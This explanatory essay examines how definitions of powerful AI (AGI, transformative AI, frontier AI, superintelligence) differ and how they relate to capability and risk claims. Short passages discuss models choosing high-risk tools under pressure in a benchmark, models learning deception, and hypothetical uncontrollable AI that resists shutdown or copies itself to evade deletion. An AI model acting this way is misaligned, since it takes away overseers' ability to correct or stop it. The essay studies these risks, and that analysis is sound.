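# Defining powerful AI, and telling claims about what it can do from claims about what could go wrong

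## Three kinds of statement: definitions, capability claims and risk claims

Powerful AI is a general label for artificial intelligence systems capable enough to be a special concern for policymakers. Narrower terms include frontier AI, transformative AI, superintelligence and the most common, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Lawmakers write such terms into statutes, companies use them in contracts and announcements, and campaigners use them in warnings. A sentence about AGI may define a word, report what a system did in a test or predict a harm. These three kinds of statement need different kinds of evidence, but a single sentence often combines two of them.

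Suppose a legislative aide says a new model isn't AGI, because AGI would do most paid work and this model can't run a warehouse. A model tester says he is wrong, because the model broke into eleven of her team's twenty practice networks. The aide replies that breaking into networks doesn't make it AGI, and each leaves thinking the other has misjudged the danger. But the aide accepts the test result, and the tester never thought the model could run a warehouse. He was applying a definition, while she was reporting a result. Both believed they were discussing danger, but neither had mentioned who might be harmed, how, or how likely that was.

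The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, describes a dispute as verbal when the parties agree on the relevant facts and differ only over the language for them. One test is to ban the contested word and see whether any disagreement remains. In the conversation above, none remains once "AGI" is banned, but many disagreements about AI would survive the test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, found that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive, but not all of it. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Clarifying the words will not settle those disagreements, but it does make them easier to find.

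### What would show each one wrong

A definition fixes what a word covers, so it cannot be false. If someone reserves "AGI" for systems that do most paid work, no experiment can refute that choice, though others can object that the definition suits its purpose badly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms and sorts them into four families. Instead of seeking a universally best definition, it asks whether the definer wants to build the technology, study its effects or regulate it. It gives American export controls in the 1990s as a cautionary example. Officials defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. As chips improved, that threshold stopped picking out the machines the controls were meant for, and officials had to move it six times within a decade, even though nobody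 had shown it to be false.

Unlike a definition, a report of usage such as "most researchers mean X by AGI" can be false. So can the statement that a system meets a definition, which under the aide's wording is a claim about what the system can do. The wording of a definition also affects the answers people give. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap is substantive, since full automation also requires employers to use the machines. But a headline that reports either date as "when experts expect AGI" hides the gap.

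A capability claim states what a system can do under stated conditions, and trials test it. One example is the tester's result that this model, with these tools and this much time, got into eleven of the twenty networks. Another team can repeat the exercise, but generalising from the result is harder. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that a capability is a disposition, like fragility. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if struck hard enough, and one measures its fragility by finding the force at which it breaks. Similarly, eleven out of twenty is a sample of performance, whereas the capability is how the model's chance of getting in varies with the difficulty of the network. They concede that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes a task difficult for a model, so most capability claims rest on samples and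 some hope that the results will carry over to new cases. Failures are also weaker evidence than successes, because a failure may show only that the testers gave up early, while a success shows that the model can do the task unless the answers had leaked into its training data.

A risk claim states what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A risk claim also needs a causal path, because the probability has to refer to a specific course of events. Suppose the tester had said that a criminal gang would use the model to get into a hospital's computers and shut them down, that the chance of this in the coming year was one in fifty, and that it would delay hundreds of operations. The aide could then have disputed the path (the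 hospital keeps good backups, or the gang cannot get the model), the probability or the severity. The tester's evidence from the eleven networks would have supported only one link in the path. A year without such an attack would not have refuted her, because she thought that was the most likely outcome. A critic would have to examine the evidence for each link, or her record over many such forecasts.

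Developers often estimate what a model can do without estimating the risk. The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits signatories to "risk modelling", which means setting out the pathways that might lead to a harm. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the Code also asks for the probability and severity of the harm, whereas companies typically just compare test results with capability thresholds.

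Some well-known definitions also make claims about capability and risk. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, repeats a 2023 definition of frontier AI as highly capable models whose abilities might be dangerous enough to "pose severe risks" to public safety and global security. This definition works well enough for drawing attention to such models. But to decide whether a particular model meets it, an inspector must assess the model's abilities and then the harm that might follow. Saying that frontier models could pose severe risks also adds very little, because the definition already includes that claim.

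### The basic vocabulary

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and most current models have learned to do this from data. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, unlike a chess program, which only plays chess. A system combines a model with other components, such as a chat window, a search tool or a content filter. The model alone and the full system can get different test results, so anyone making a capability claim has to state which one was tested.

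Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. People write it as a power of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by twenty-five zeros. Regulators like it because it is comparatively easy to observe. Sarma and colleagues nonetheless call such input measures crude, because the same amount of compute does not always produce the same capability and a developer can aim to stay just under a threshold.

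A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. It produces a single number, which is convenient but leaves out detail. Voudouris and colleagues point out that an average mark in mathematics does not show whether a model struggled with large numbers or with long chains of reasoning. Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give, through better prompts, extra tools, more computing time per question or further training. If testers make little effort at this, a low score is weak evidence of what a determined attacker would get. The Code of Practice requires testers to at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model.

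A system's capability is what it can do, and its tendency, which much of the literature calls propensity, is what it does when left to choose. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of a system that can write malicious code but does so only when explicitly asked. A test of its coding ability would not reveal this restraint. Models can also tend to choose high-risk actions that they lack the capability to carry out. *PropensityBench* gave models simulated access to powerful tools and put them under pressure, for instance by making resources scarce. The models frequently chose the high-risk tools, although they could not have carried out such actions unaided.

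Voudouris and colleagues describe both capabilities and tendencies with one formula, *p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*), which gives the probability of a behaviour *v* given features *π* of the situation and hidden properties *θ* of the system. The tester keeps the system fixed, varies the situation and measures how the probability changes. To measure a capability, the tester varies the difficulty, such as the number of digits in a sum. To measure a tendency, the tester varies the incentives, such as whether the user appears malicious or whether anyone seems to be monitoring. Neither measurement can replace the other, because a model might do well on the hardest sums and still lie when given a slight incentive.

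Published usage doesn't always follow this formula. The Code lists capabilities and propensities separately, and adds "affordances", such as access to tools and the level of human oversight. It classes "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, although under the formula above, a success rate that drops as tasks get harder looks like a fact about capability. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, uses "capabilities" to mean the actions an agent can take with its tools, such as running code or searching the internet. In this sense, an agent gains a capability when its owner connects a browser, even though the underlying model hasn't changed. The framework also treats systems with more capabilities as "inherently riskier". That is a sensible rule for deciding which agents to inspect first, but it is not yet a risk claim, because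 it leaves out what the agent would do with the browser and to whom.

Uplift measures how much access to a model raises a person's chance of completing a task. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only a baseline, often internet access. Suppose 30 per cent of novices finish a laboratory protocol with the internet alone, and 45 per cent finish it with both the internet and the model. The uplift is then 15 percentage points. The comparison matters to risk because a model that provides alarming facts adds little if people can find them just as easily with a search engine.

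A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance that a capability leads to harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. It can reduce the risk without removing the hazard, which is the thing with the potential to cause harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives an example from safety engineering. A factory can remove a hazard by replacing its inflammable materials. If it keeps them and installs fire extinguishers, it reduces the risk, but an unforeseen chain of events can still start a fire. A model that knows how to write attack code but refuses is like the factory with extinguishers, while one that never learned how is like the factory that replaced its materials.

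### What "can" and "risk" leave open

Most capability claims use the word "can", which has two common readings. The tester's model may have got into eleven networks on its first try at each, or it may have had ten tries at each and got into eleven at least once. The second is a much weaker performance, because repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success. Some developers report pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes its use in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both readings are legitimate. The second suits tasks where one success is enough, such as a burglar trying every window of a house, and the first suits tasks that must be done right every time, such as a pharmacist measuring a dose.

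Two figures from early 2026 for the length of task that AI could complete differ roughly tenfold, probably mostly because they use different standards of success. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. Sarma and colleagues, citing the independent evaluator METR, gave a figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but that was the length of task at which the model succeeded half the time. Newer models have since exceeded both figures.

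"Risk" is even more ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five technical senses. A risk can be an unwanted event, such as lung cancer, or the cause of one, such as smoking. It can also be the probability of an unwanted event, as in the statement that the risk of smoking-related disease shortening a smoker's life is about 50 per cent. In many technical disciplines, the standard sense is now the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the severity. On that definition, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths is the same risk as the certainty of ten deaths, though few ministers would treat them alike. Finally, decision theorists speak of "decision under risk" when the probabilities are known.

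In AI policy, the word "risk" causes the most trouble when it means a source of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" as a risk, next to "competitive dynamics", and reports a severity score and a likelihood of catastrophic harm for each. A capability is not itself a harm, so the experts were presumably scoring the harms they imagined would follow from it, and two of them could give the same score while imagining quite different disasters. Similarly, "The risk from AI rose this year" could mean that a new source of harm appeared, that a familiar harm became more probable, or that the expected loss grew because more people are now exposed to the harm.

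Adding a qualifier to "risk" may not make its meaning clear. "Systemic risks", for example, has two nearly opposite meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise from changes in human behaviour, organisations or society rather than directly from AI capabilities. The EU's AI Act uses it for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

### Who says what to whom

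Developers make capability claims to customers and investors, usually favourable ones, and less favourable ones to regulators. Evaluators report test results to developers and governments. A team deciding whether to release a model needs to know which version was tested, with which tools, over how many attempts, and whether safeguards were on. Legislators write definitions that companies must follow, and a company's lawyers need to be able to tell whether a definition covers the company, preferably before the training run ends. Courts may later interpret the definition differently. The Institute for Law & AI notes that judges in many jurisdictions give legal terms their ordinary meaning, so "frontier AI" in a statute might not mean what specialists take it to mean.

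Campaigners mostly bring risk claims to legislators and the public. This makes sense, because a voter deciding whether to support a law needs to know what might happen, how likely it is and whether the law would help, and a benchmark score is of little use for that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, technical senses of "risk" have had virtually no influence on everyday speech, so when a campaigner uses the word to mean an expected loss, most listeners will probably hear that something bad may happen. Specialists also misunderstand each other. Sarma and colleagues imagine a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because one is forecasting when a capability will first appear and the other when it will affect the economy.

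"Capabilities communication" is a convenient label for telling an audience what AI systems can do, and "risk communication" is one for telling them what could go wrong. Neither is a settled technical category in AI policy, although risk communication has a longer history in public health. A single press release may well contain both.

Anyone who has to write or judge such statements first chooses a definition, measures systems against it and writes it into law or a contract. Next, they state capabilities and risks. They then separate the two where a statement mixes them, choose a message that suits its audience and take legal responsibility for it.

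## Choosing a definition of powerful AI for a purpose

The sensible way to choose a definition is to name the purpose, pick the kind of definition that serves it, and then test the wording. Many people instead start from a word they have heard, usually "AGI", and try to discover what it really means, as though that were already settled.

### Purposes and families

Each of the Institute for Law & AI's three purposes needs a different definition. An engineer who wants to build advanced AI needs a definition that describes the finished system or the route to it. A researcher who studies the effects of AI needs one that connects the technology to those effects. A regulator needs one that officials can use to decide which systems a rule covers.

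The Institute's four families of definitions describe different things. Definitions by form, such as "AGI" and "superintelligence", describe the system itself, including how general or autonomous it is. Definitions by development path describe how the system comes about. One example is "seed AI", which AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, explains as an AI good enough at programming AI to set off a cycle of self-improvement. Definitions by effect on society, such as "transformative AI", describe the technology's effects on the economy or political life and leave its inner workings open. Definitions by dangerous capability describe particular abilities that could lead to extreme harm, such as designing a pathogen.

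Definitions based on form or development path suit people who want to build the technology, while those based on effects or dangerous capabilities suit people who study it. A regulator could use any of the four, but the Institute thinks effects or capabilities usually work better. The law is concerned with whether people get hurt, and a system can hurt people without having anything like a general mind.

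Definitions by form still have advantages. They are familiar, and they don't tie a rule to one engineering method. They also let the public argue about what companies say they are trying to build. A parliament that wants to debate whether anyone should build AGI needs the term, even if half its members doubt AGI is possible.

The choice of definition affects findings as well as arguments. The Institute cites work by Murdick and others showing that the definition of "AI research" determines which measures analysts use to compare countries, and so which country seems to be ahead. It also cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers prefer to define AI by technical function and policymakers by human-like performance. They suspect that the policymakers' preference inclines them to think about future threats.

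### Six criteria, and definitions that fail them

The legal researcher Jonas Schuett proposed six requirements for a legal definition of AI, and the Institute applies them to definitions of advanced AI. Each requirement is easiest to understand from a definition that doesn't meet it.

1. It should not cover too much. "Software that outperforms people at a mental task" covers every pocket calculator.
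2. It should not cover too little. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit.
3. It should be precise. "Advanced AI" fails unless the writer adds what counts as advanced.
4. It should be understandable. "APS-AI", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term for systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, means nothing to a juror who hasn't read his report.
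5. It should be practicable, so that an official with ordinary means can apply it. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the thesis that a program can have a mind in the same sense as a person. A rule about strong AI in that sense would give an inspector nothing to inspect.
6. It should be flexible. The American export threshold for "high-performance computers", which officials had to move six times in a decade, was not.

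The Institute adds a possible seventh, which it calls *ex ante* clarity. A developer should be able to tell, before releasing a model and ideally before building it, whether it will fall under the definition. Any definition that depends on a model's effect on society makes this difficult, because the effect comes after release.

No wording does well on all seven. A numerical definition is precise but soon goes out of date, while a phrase like "highly capable" lasts for decades because it is vague. Legislators also know least about a technology when it is new, which is when a definition is easiest to change. If they choose a proxy that tracks their concern poorly, or that later stops tracking it, the law will keep regulating the proxy.

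### AGI

The meaning of "AGI" has changed a lot. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A later test required a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the term caught on around 2000 among researchers who thought their colleagues had become too focused on single tasks such as chess. Machines continued to struggle with physical objects, and the common definitions dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

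OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This sets a level of performance (better than humans), a breadth (most valuable work) and a requirement of autonomy. It leaves open which humans, whether physical work counts, and whether "most" refers to the number of jobs, the hours or the wages. These gaps matter because OpenAI promises in the Charter to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which nobody can judge without first deciding what counts as success.

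OpenAI has since used looser wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI* applies the term to systems that are "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or economic value. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) uses "AGI" twice without defining it. In 2024, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told an interviewer that the two of them would probably not agree even on the year AGI arrived. A term this vague can work in a mission statement, but it is probably too vague for a promise to stop competing.

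"Human level" is also hard to use as a standard because, as Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out, people differ enormously in what they can do, and a machine may be far above them in one ability and far below in another. The essay replaces the single level with three grades. "Human-competitive" systems perform a broad range of tasks about as well as a typical person, "expert-competitive" systems perform most tasks as well as an expert, and full AGI performs essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as the top experts, which no human being can do. Someone who says "AGI" could mean any of the three, and the lowest grade is far below the highest.

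Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, regretted the word for a different reason. In a remark quoted under the online guide *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, he called it confusing because it stresses generality above everything else. He said that GPT-3, an early language model, was general, but that nobody felt comfortable calling it AGI because people wanted human competence.

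### Transformative AI

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI by its consequences, as AI that would set off a change "comparable to" the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. The definition doesn't require a particular level of intelligence or range of abilities. One very capable system could meet it, and so could thousands of narrow ones working in different industries.

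That openness suits a researcher who cares about consequences and doesn't want to guess at designs, but it also causes confusion. One specialist quoted in *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* complains that people sometimes use the term for a particular system and sometimes for a general state of affairs. Readers must also decide for themselves what counts as "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution.

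Ajeya Cotra tried to make the idea measurable in 2020. She defined transformative AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. Because of that assumption, the definition depends on the effect software could have rather than the effect it has, so a system might qualify before it leaves the laboratory. Cotra has confirmed that a system that could have sped up growth tenfold still counts if its owners use it for military advantage instead. The drawback is that someone has to estimate the effect on world growth of software that hardly anyone has adopted. Economic growth is also an odd measure of some transformations, such as human extinction, which would not show up as growth.

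### "Powerful AI" in Amodei's sense

"Powerful AI" can serve as a loose general label, but Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, uses it for something specific. Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He avoids "AGI" because he finds it imprecise and thinks it has gathered too much science fiction and hype. In its place he gives a list of properties:

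- The model is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
- It can do whatever a person working remotely can do through a computer, from sending messages to ordering materials and directing experiments.
- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and carry them out alone, asking for clarification when it needs to.
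- It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer.
- Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together.

He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The list is more precise than a single phrase because a critic can examine each property separately. It also includes quantity, which the other definitions by form leave out. Most definitions of AGI don't distinguish between one tireless expert, who might transform a laboratory, and a million of them, who might transform a country.

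The list doesn't mention any harms. Amodei wrote it for an essay about the benefits of AI, and in January 2026 he repeated it in *The Adolescence of Technology* to describe the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him. Readers who disagree about the danger can therefore use the same definition.

The term "powerful AI" may not avoid the science-fiction associations of "AGI". Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* objects that only a tiny number of people inside the AI world associate "AGI" with science fiction. To almost everyone else, it argues, millions of tireless Nobel-level minds in a datacenter will sound like science fiction whatever the label. That seems right, and it suggests that Amodei's term improves on "AGI" more in precision than in tone.

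### Frontier AI

"Frontier AI" has two meanings, and over time a model can stop fitting one while still fitting the other. In the relative sense, it means the most advanced models at a given time, so every frontier model eventually stops being one. Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 definition is based on severe risks, and a dangerous model does not become harmless because a better one has overtaken it. A regulator who relied on the relative sense would stop regulating such a model just as more people were gaining access to it.

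The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by Chinese and international contributors, takes a relative approach but widens it to include the agents and robots that developers build on models, as well as the models at the edge of capability in general-purpose or specialised domains. It sets no fixed threshold for training compute, and the boundary moves with the technology and with a system's tools and permissions. This makes the definition very flexible but gives companies little clarity in advance, because a company cannot know during training where the boundary will be when training ends.

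Other critics object to the word "frontier" itself. In *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue that Americans have long treated a frontier as a place where the rules are loose and the land is free for the taking. They compare AI companies that train models on copyrighted work with the gold miners of 1840s California, who trespassed on public land and still staked private claims to what they found. Before Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, wrote that OpenAI had coined the term and that the government had let the industry set the agenda (quoted in Nerlich, 2023).

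Sanders and Schneier's parallel with the gold rush doesn't show that the word "frontier" has made any legislator more lenient. Companies would have had the same commercial reasons to use copyrighted work if their models had been called something else. It is much clearer that the word is flattering. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* observes that "frontier" tends to be well received in Washington, where President Kennedy had his "New Frontier", and that a speaker who uses it may sound sympathetic to industry. This matters less in a statute, because the legal effect depends mostly on the definition. In a speech, the audience hears only the word. The phrase "the most capable current models" also describes models relative to others, without flattering them.

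### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves "superintelligence" for a mind that far outperforms people at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". Other definitions differ over whom the machine must outperform. In 2023 OpenAI described systems that exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. *Keep the Future Human* requires a system to outperform the collective expertise of humanity.

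Some people now call a system superintelligent if it beats experts at certain kinds of programming. Some people who work on AI safety propose to stop defending the word "superintelligence" against looser uses and to reserve "overwhelming superintelligence" for the kind they fear most, an AI so far beyond humanity as a whole that it could out-plan everyone. They reason that people will always find new uses for a popular word but that nobody will want to borrow a clumsy one.

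Some of their colleagues would keep the term "superintelligence". They think Bostrom's definition is clear enough, and that careful thinkers shouldn't abandon a term whenever a marketing department takes it up. Another objection is that whether an AI can overwhelm humanity depends on humanity's defences as well as the AI's intelligence, so the same system might overwhelm a careless world and fail against a prepared one. An AI might also take over without being superintelligent. For these reasons one critic prefers "takeover-capable AI", which names the danger directly and moves the definition from the family of form to the family of dangerous capability. This definition is harder to apply, because an assessor would have to judge the world's defences as well as the model.

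### One system, eight definitions

An AI system could write, repair and attack software better than any human team, and work for weeks without help, yet be weak at everything else. It might draft poor legal briefs, misread biology papers and be unable to plan a marketing campaign.

| Definition | Breadth required | Level required | Other conditions | Does the software system qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
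| AGI in OpenAI's Charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | High autonomy | No, it lacks breadth |
| Transformative AI, Karnofsky | None | None | A transition like the Industrial Revolution | Nobody can say yet |
| Transformative AI, Cotra | None | None | Tenfold faster growth if people use it wherever profitable | Doubtful, unless it builds better successors |
| Powerful AI as Amodei defines it | Most relevant fields | Above a Nobel Prize winner | Long independent work, computer access, millions of fast copies | No, though it may meet several conditions |
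| Frontier AI, World Internet Conference | General or specialised | At the edge of current capability | None | Yes, while it leads in software |
| Frontier AI, Anderljung and colleagues | A foundation model, which suits many tasks | Highly capable | Could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks | Probably, if developers built it on such a model |
| Superintelligence, Bostrom | Virtually all domains | Far above humans | None | No |
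| Overwhelming superintelligence | Enough to out-plan humanity | Far above humanity as a whole | None | No, though it might help to build one |

Keep the Future Human would probably put the system in its lowest grade, "narrow AI", with chess programs and voice assistants. But the system might well count as seed AI, because programming is the skill seed AI needs. It might also count as "uncontrollable AI", which AISafety.info explains as an AI that can defeat any measure people take to correct or restrict it, since hacking skill alone could be enough to do that.

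### Dangerous systems that are not general

The imagined system could shut down a hospital even though it meets none of the definitions in the table that require breadth. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI, however AGI is defined. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks that apply when a system has specific dangerous capabilities, whether or not it has general intelligence.

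Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* makes the argument at more length. AI has so far improved unevenly, with models far ahead of people in some areas and far behind in others. If that continues, the first large-scale harms will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. An expert who wants to make a new biological weapon needs a model that is good at biology, but doesn't need it to be good at poetry. Transformer adds that the focus on AGI makes it easy for sceptics to dismiss all the risks together, on the grounds that AGI is distant or that nobody can define it.

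Transformer makes an exception for loss of control, which it says depends on AGI. The definition of uncontrollable AI gives some reason to doubt this. If a system were better at breaking into computers than any defender was at protecting them, it could copy itself faster than people could delete the copies, even without understanding biology or law. It would also need a tendency to resist shutdown, but that doesn't seem to require generality either.

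A definition for regulators should start from the harm they want to prevent. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) makes a similar argument about AI in general, saying that a chatbot that talks to children and an algorithm that sets prices have different effects and need different rules. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible".

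Suppose the legislative aide who argued with the model tester now has to draft a bill about AI that breaks into networks. "AGI" would be the wrong trigger for the bill because it would miss a system like the one above. He might instead write "a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help". Any legislator could understand this, and it won't go out of date when chips improve. But "well-defended" is vague, so an official would need an agreed set of test networks. The developer also can't be sure before training whether the model will have the ability. The aide could add a threshold of training compute to give developers earlier warning, but he would have to keep updating it.

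### "Intelligence" or "capabilities"

Several of these definitions depend on the word "intelligence". Amodei's first property is about "pure intelligence", though he says in a footnote that he means a general ability to solve problems. Some AI safety researchers would avoid the word in discussions of catastrophic risk and say "capabilities" or "competence" instead.

Their case against the word "intelligence" is partly about its associations. Many people connect intelligence with being conscious, alive or emotional, but a machine can be dangerous without being any of these. The word also has links with harmful ideologies. It makes people think of mathematics more readily than of politics, although skill at manipulating people may be the greater worry. And it lets critics dismiss any achievement as not *true* intelligence, even though a model that breaks into a bank's computers has done so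 whether or not it understood anything.

The proposal also simplifies the main argument for worrying about general AI. That argument has two steps: developers are on course to build generally capable systems, and such systems are likely to outcompete or overpower people. The widening abilities of successive models can support the first step without a theory of mind. History can support the second, since humans displaced other species through language and technology, even though some animals may be cleverer in their own ways. The proposal applies only to discussions of risk, so a scientist who studies whether a model understands what it reads still needs the older vocabulary.

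One objection to replacing "intelligence" with "capabilities" is that "capabilities" sounds like a list of optional features. A listener told that a future AI might be very good at deception may reasonably ask why anyone would add that ability. Developers may not have to add it deliberately. A model that learns to predict people well in order to be useful to them has learned much of what a liar needs, just as a program that learns to win at chess may learn to set traps. Several companies are also trying to build systems that are good at everything. But this answer relies on abilities arriving together, and "intelligence" is the ordinary word for whatever makes them do so. A speaker who drops that word may lose the most natural explanation of why developers can't simply leave deception out.

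Another reply recommends varying the wording, using "capabilities" in one sentence and "cognitive ability" or "planning and inference" in the next. A listener who follows the point in one phrasing but not in another will notice the confusion and can ask about it. Phrases such as "cognitive ability" also make clear that the subject is thinking, not the strength of a robot's arm.

Varied wording probably helps in conversation, because the listener can interrupt, but it would be a mistake in a statute, because a court may take two different words to mean two different things. Naming capabilities also keeps a definition out of an old scientific dispute about whether general intelligence exists. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". If she is right, a definition based on general intelligence describes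 nothing, but one that names tasks still works.

### What the wording changes

Exercises held in 2024, which RAND described as set on the "day after" AGI, give some evidence that definitions affect policy. According to Sarma and colleagues, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had to prepare. These two influences are hard to separate, because someone who sets a low bar for AGI also expects it sooner and will want measures that work quickly. The finding supports agreeing on a definition before such an exercise begins, but it doesn't show how much disagreement would remain.

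Different policies also call for different definitions. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it starts to change society measurably. Security measures have to respond to the first, because a dangerous capability can matter before the system is on sale. Policies on jobs and education can wait for signs of the last. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across whole sectors. AI may well spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A ministry that used a single "AGI date" to plan for both security and employment would probably act too late on security or too early on employment.

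Survey forecasts vary with how the question defines and words the milestone. The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey, between machines that outperform people at every task and the full automation of labour, was 104 years in the 2022 survey, with medians of 2060 and 2164. In a single year, the first median moved 13 years closer and the second 48. Even within one definition, asking the question differently can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. Descriptions of the survey can also be inconsistent. Sarma and colleagues explain the earlier milestone in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar.

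In early 2026 the 2023 survey was still the latest of its size, but other forecasting methods gave earlier dates. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Cotra's model of transformative AI gave a median of around 2050 when she published it in 2020. Analysts who put newer trends into such models get dates around 2030, because progress has been faster than the models originally assumed.

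The website's date is not directly comparable with the surveys' dates. A prediction platform must eventually mark forecasts right or wrong, so it has to pick a narrower target than "AGI", and narrower targets tend to be reached earlier. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the shift towards earlier dates holds across definitions, but that any exact date depends heavily on the wording and the method.

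A person's forecasts are easier to follow if the definition stays fixed. In 2024, Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. By June 2026, he thought it was likely if capability kept growing with computing power for another year or two. He was still describing his "country of geniuses in a datacenter", so a reader can tell that only his forecast had changed.

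## Measuring whether a system meets a definition

Before anyone can test whether a system meets a definition such as "AI that does most paid work", somebody has to choose which people to compare the system with, which areas of ability count, which tasks represent each area, what score counts as a pass, and how to combine the results into one verdict.

The wording of the legislative aide's definition allows several tests, which can give different results. Suppose he asks the model tester to apply it, and she gives 100 tasks from paid jobs to the model and to workers. The model does better than first-year workers on 70 tasks, but better than workers with ten years' experience on only 40. If she then weights each task by the hours people spend on it, and the model loses every task that involves lifting or driving, its score may fall below half even against first-year workers.

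### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems on a grid of performance and generality, instead of drawing a single line between AGI and everything else. Performance has five levels above "no AI". Generality is either narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills).

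| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and Llama 2 in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess program Deep Blue | None |
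| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English. This makes the second level, Competent AGI, harder to reach than it sounds, because a system has to translate as well as the median translator and program as well as the median programmer, and no single person does all of that.

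Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most tasks. In 2023 the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so their overall rating was Emerging AGI. The grid also lists them as Competent narrow AI for the tasks they did well. That is probably why *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) wrongly reports that Morris and colleagues did not rate them as AGI at any level.

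The framework rates what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so a law that keeps a system out of hospitals doesn't lower its level. But Morris and colleagues admit that performance in use may fall short of the rating. They put DALL-E 2 at Expert level and suggest that in practice it might be only Competent, because most people couldn't write the prompts that produced its best pictures.

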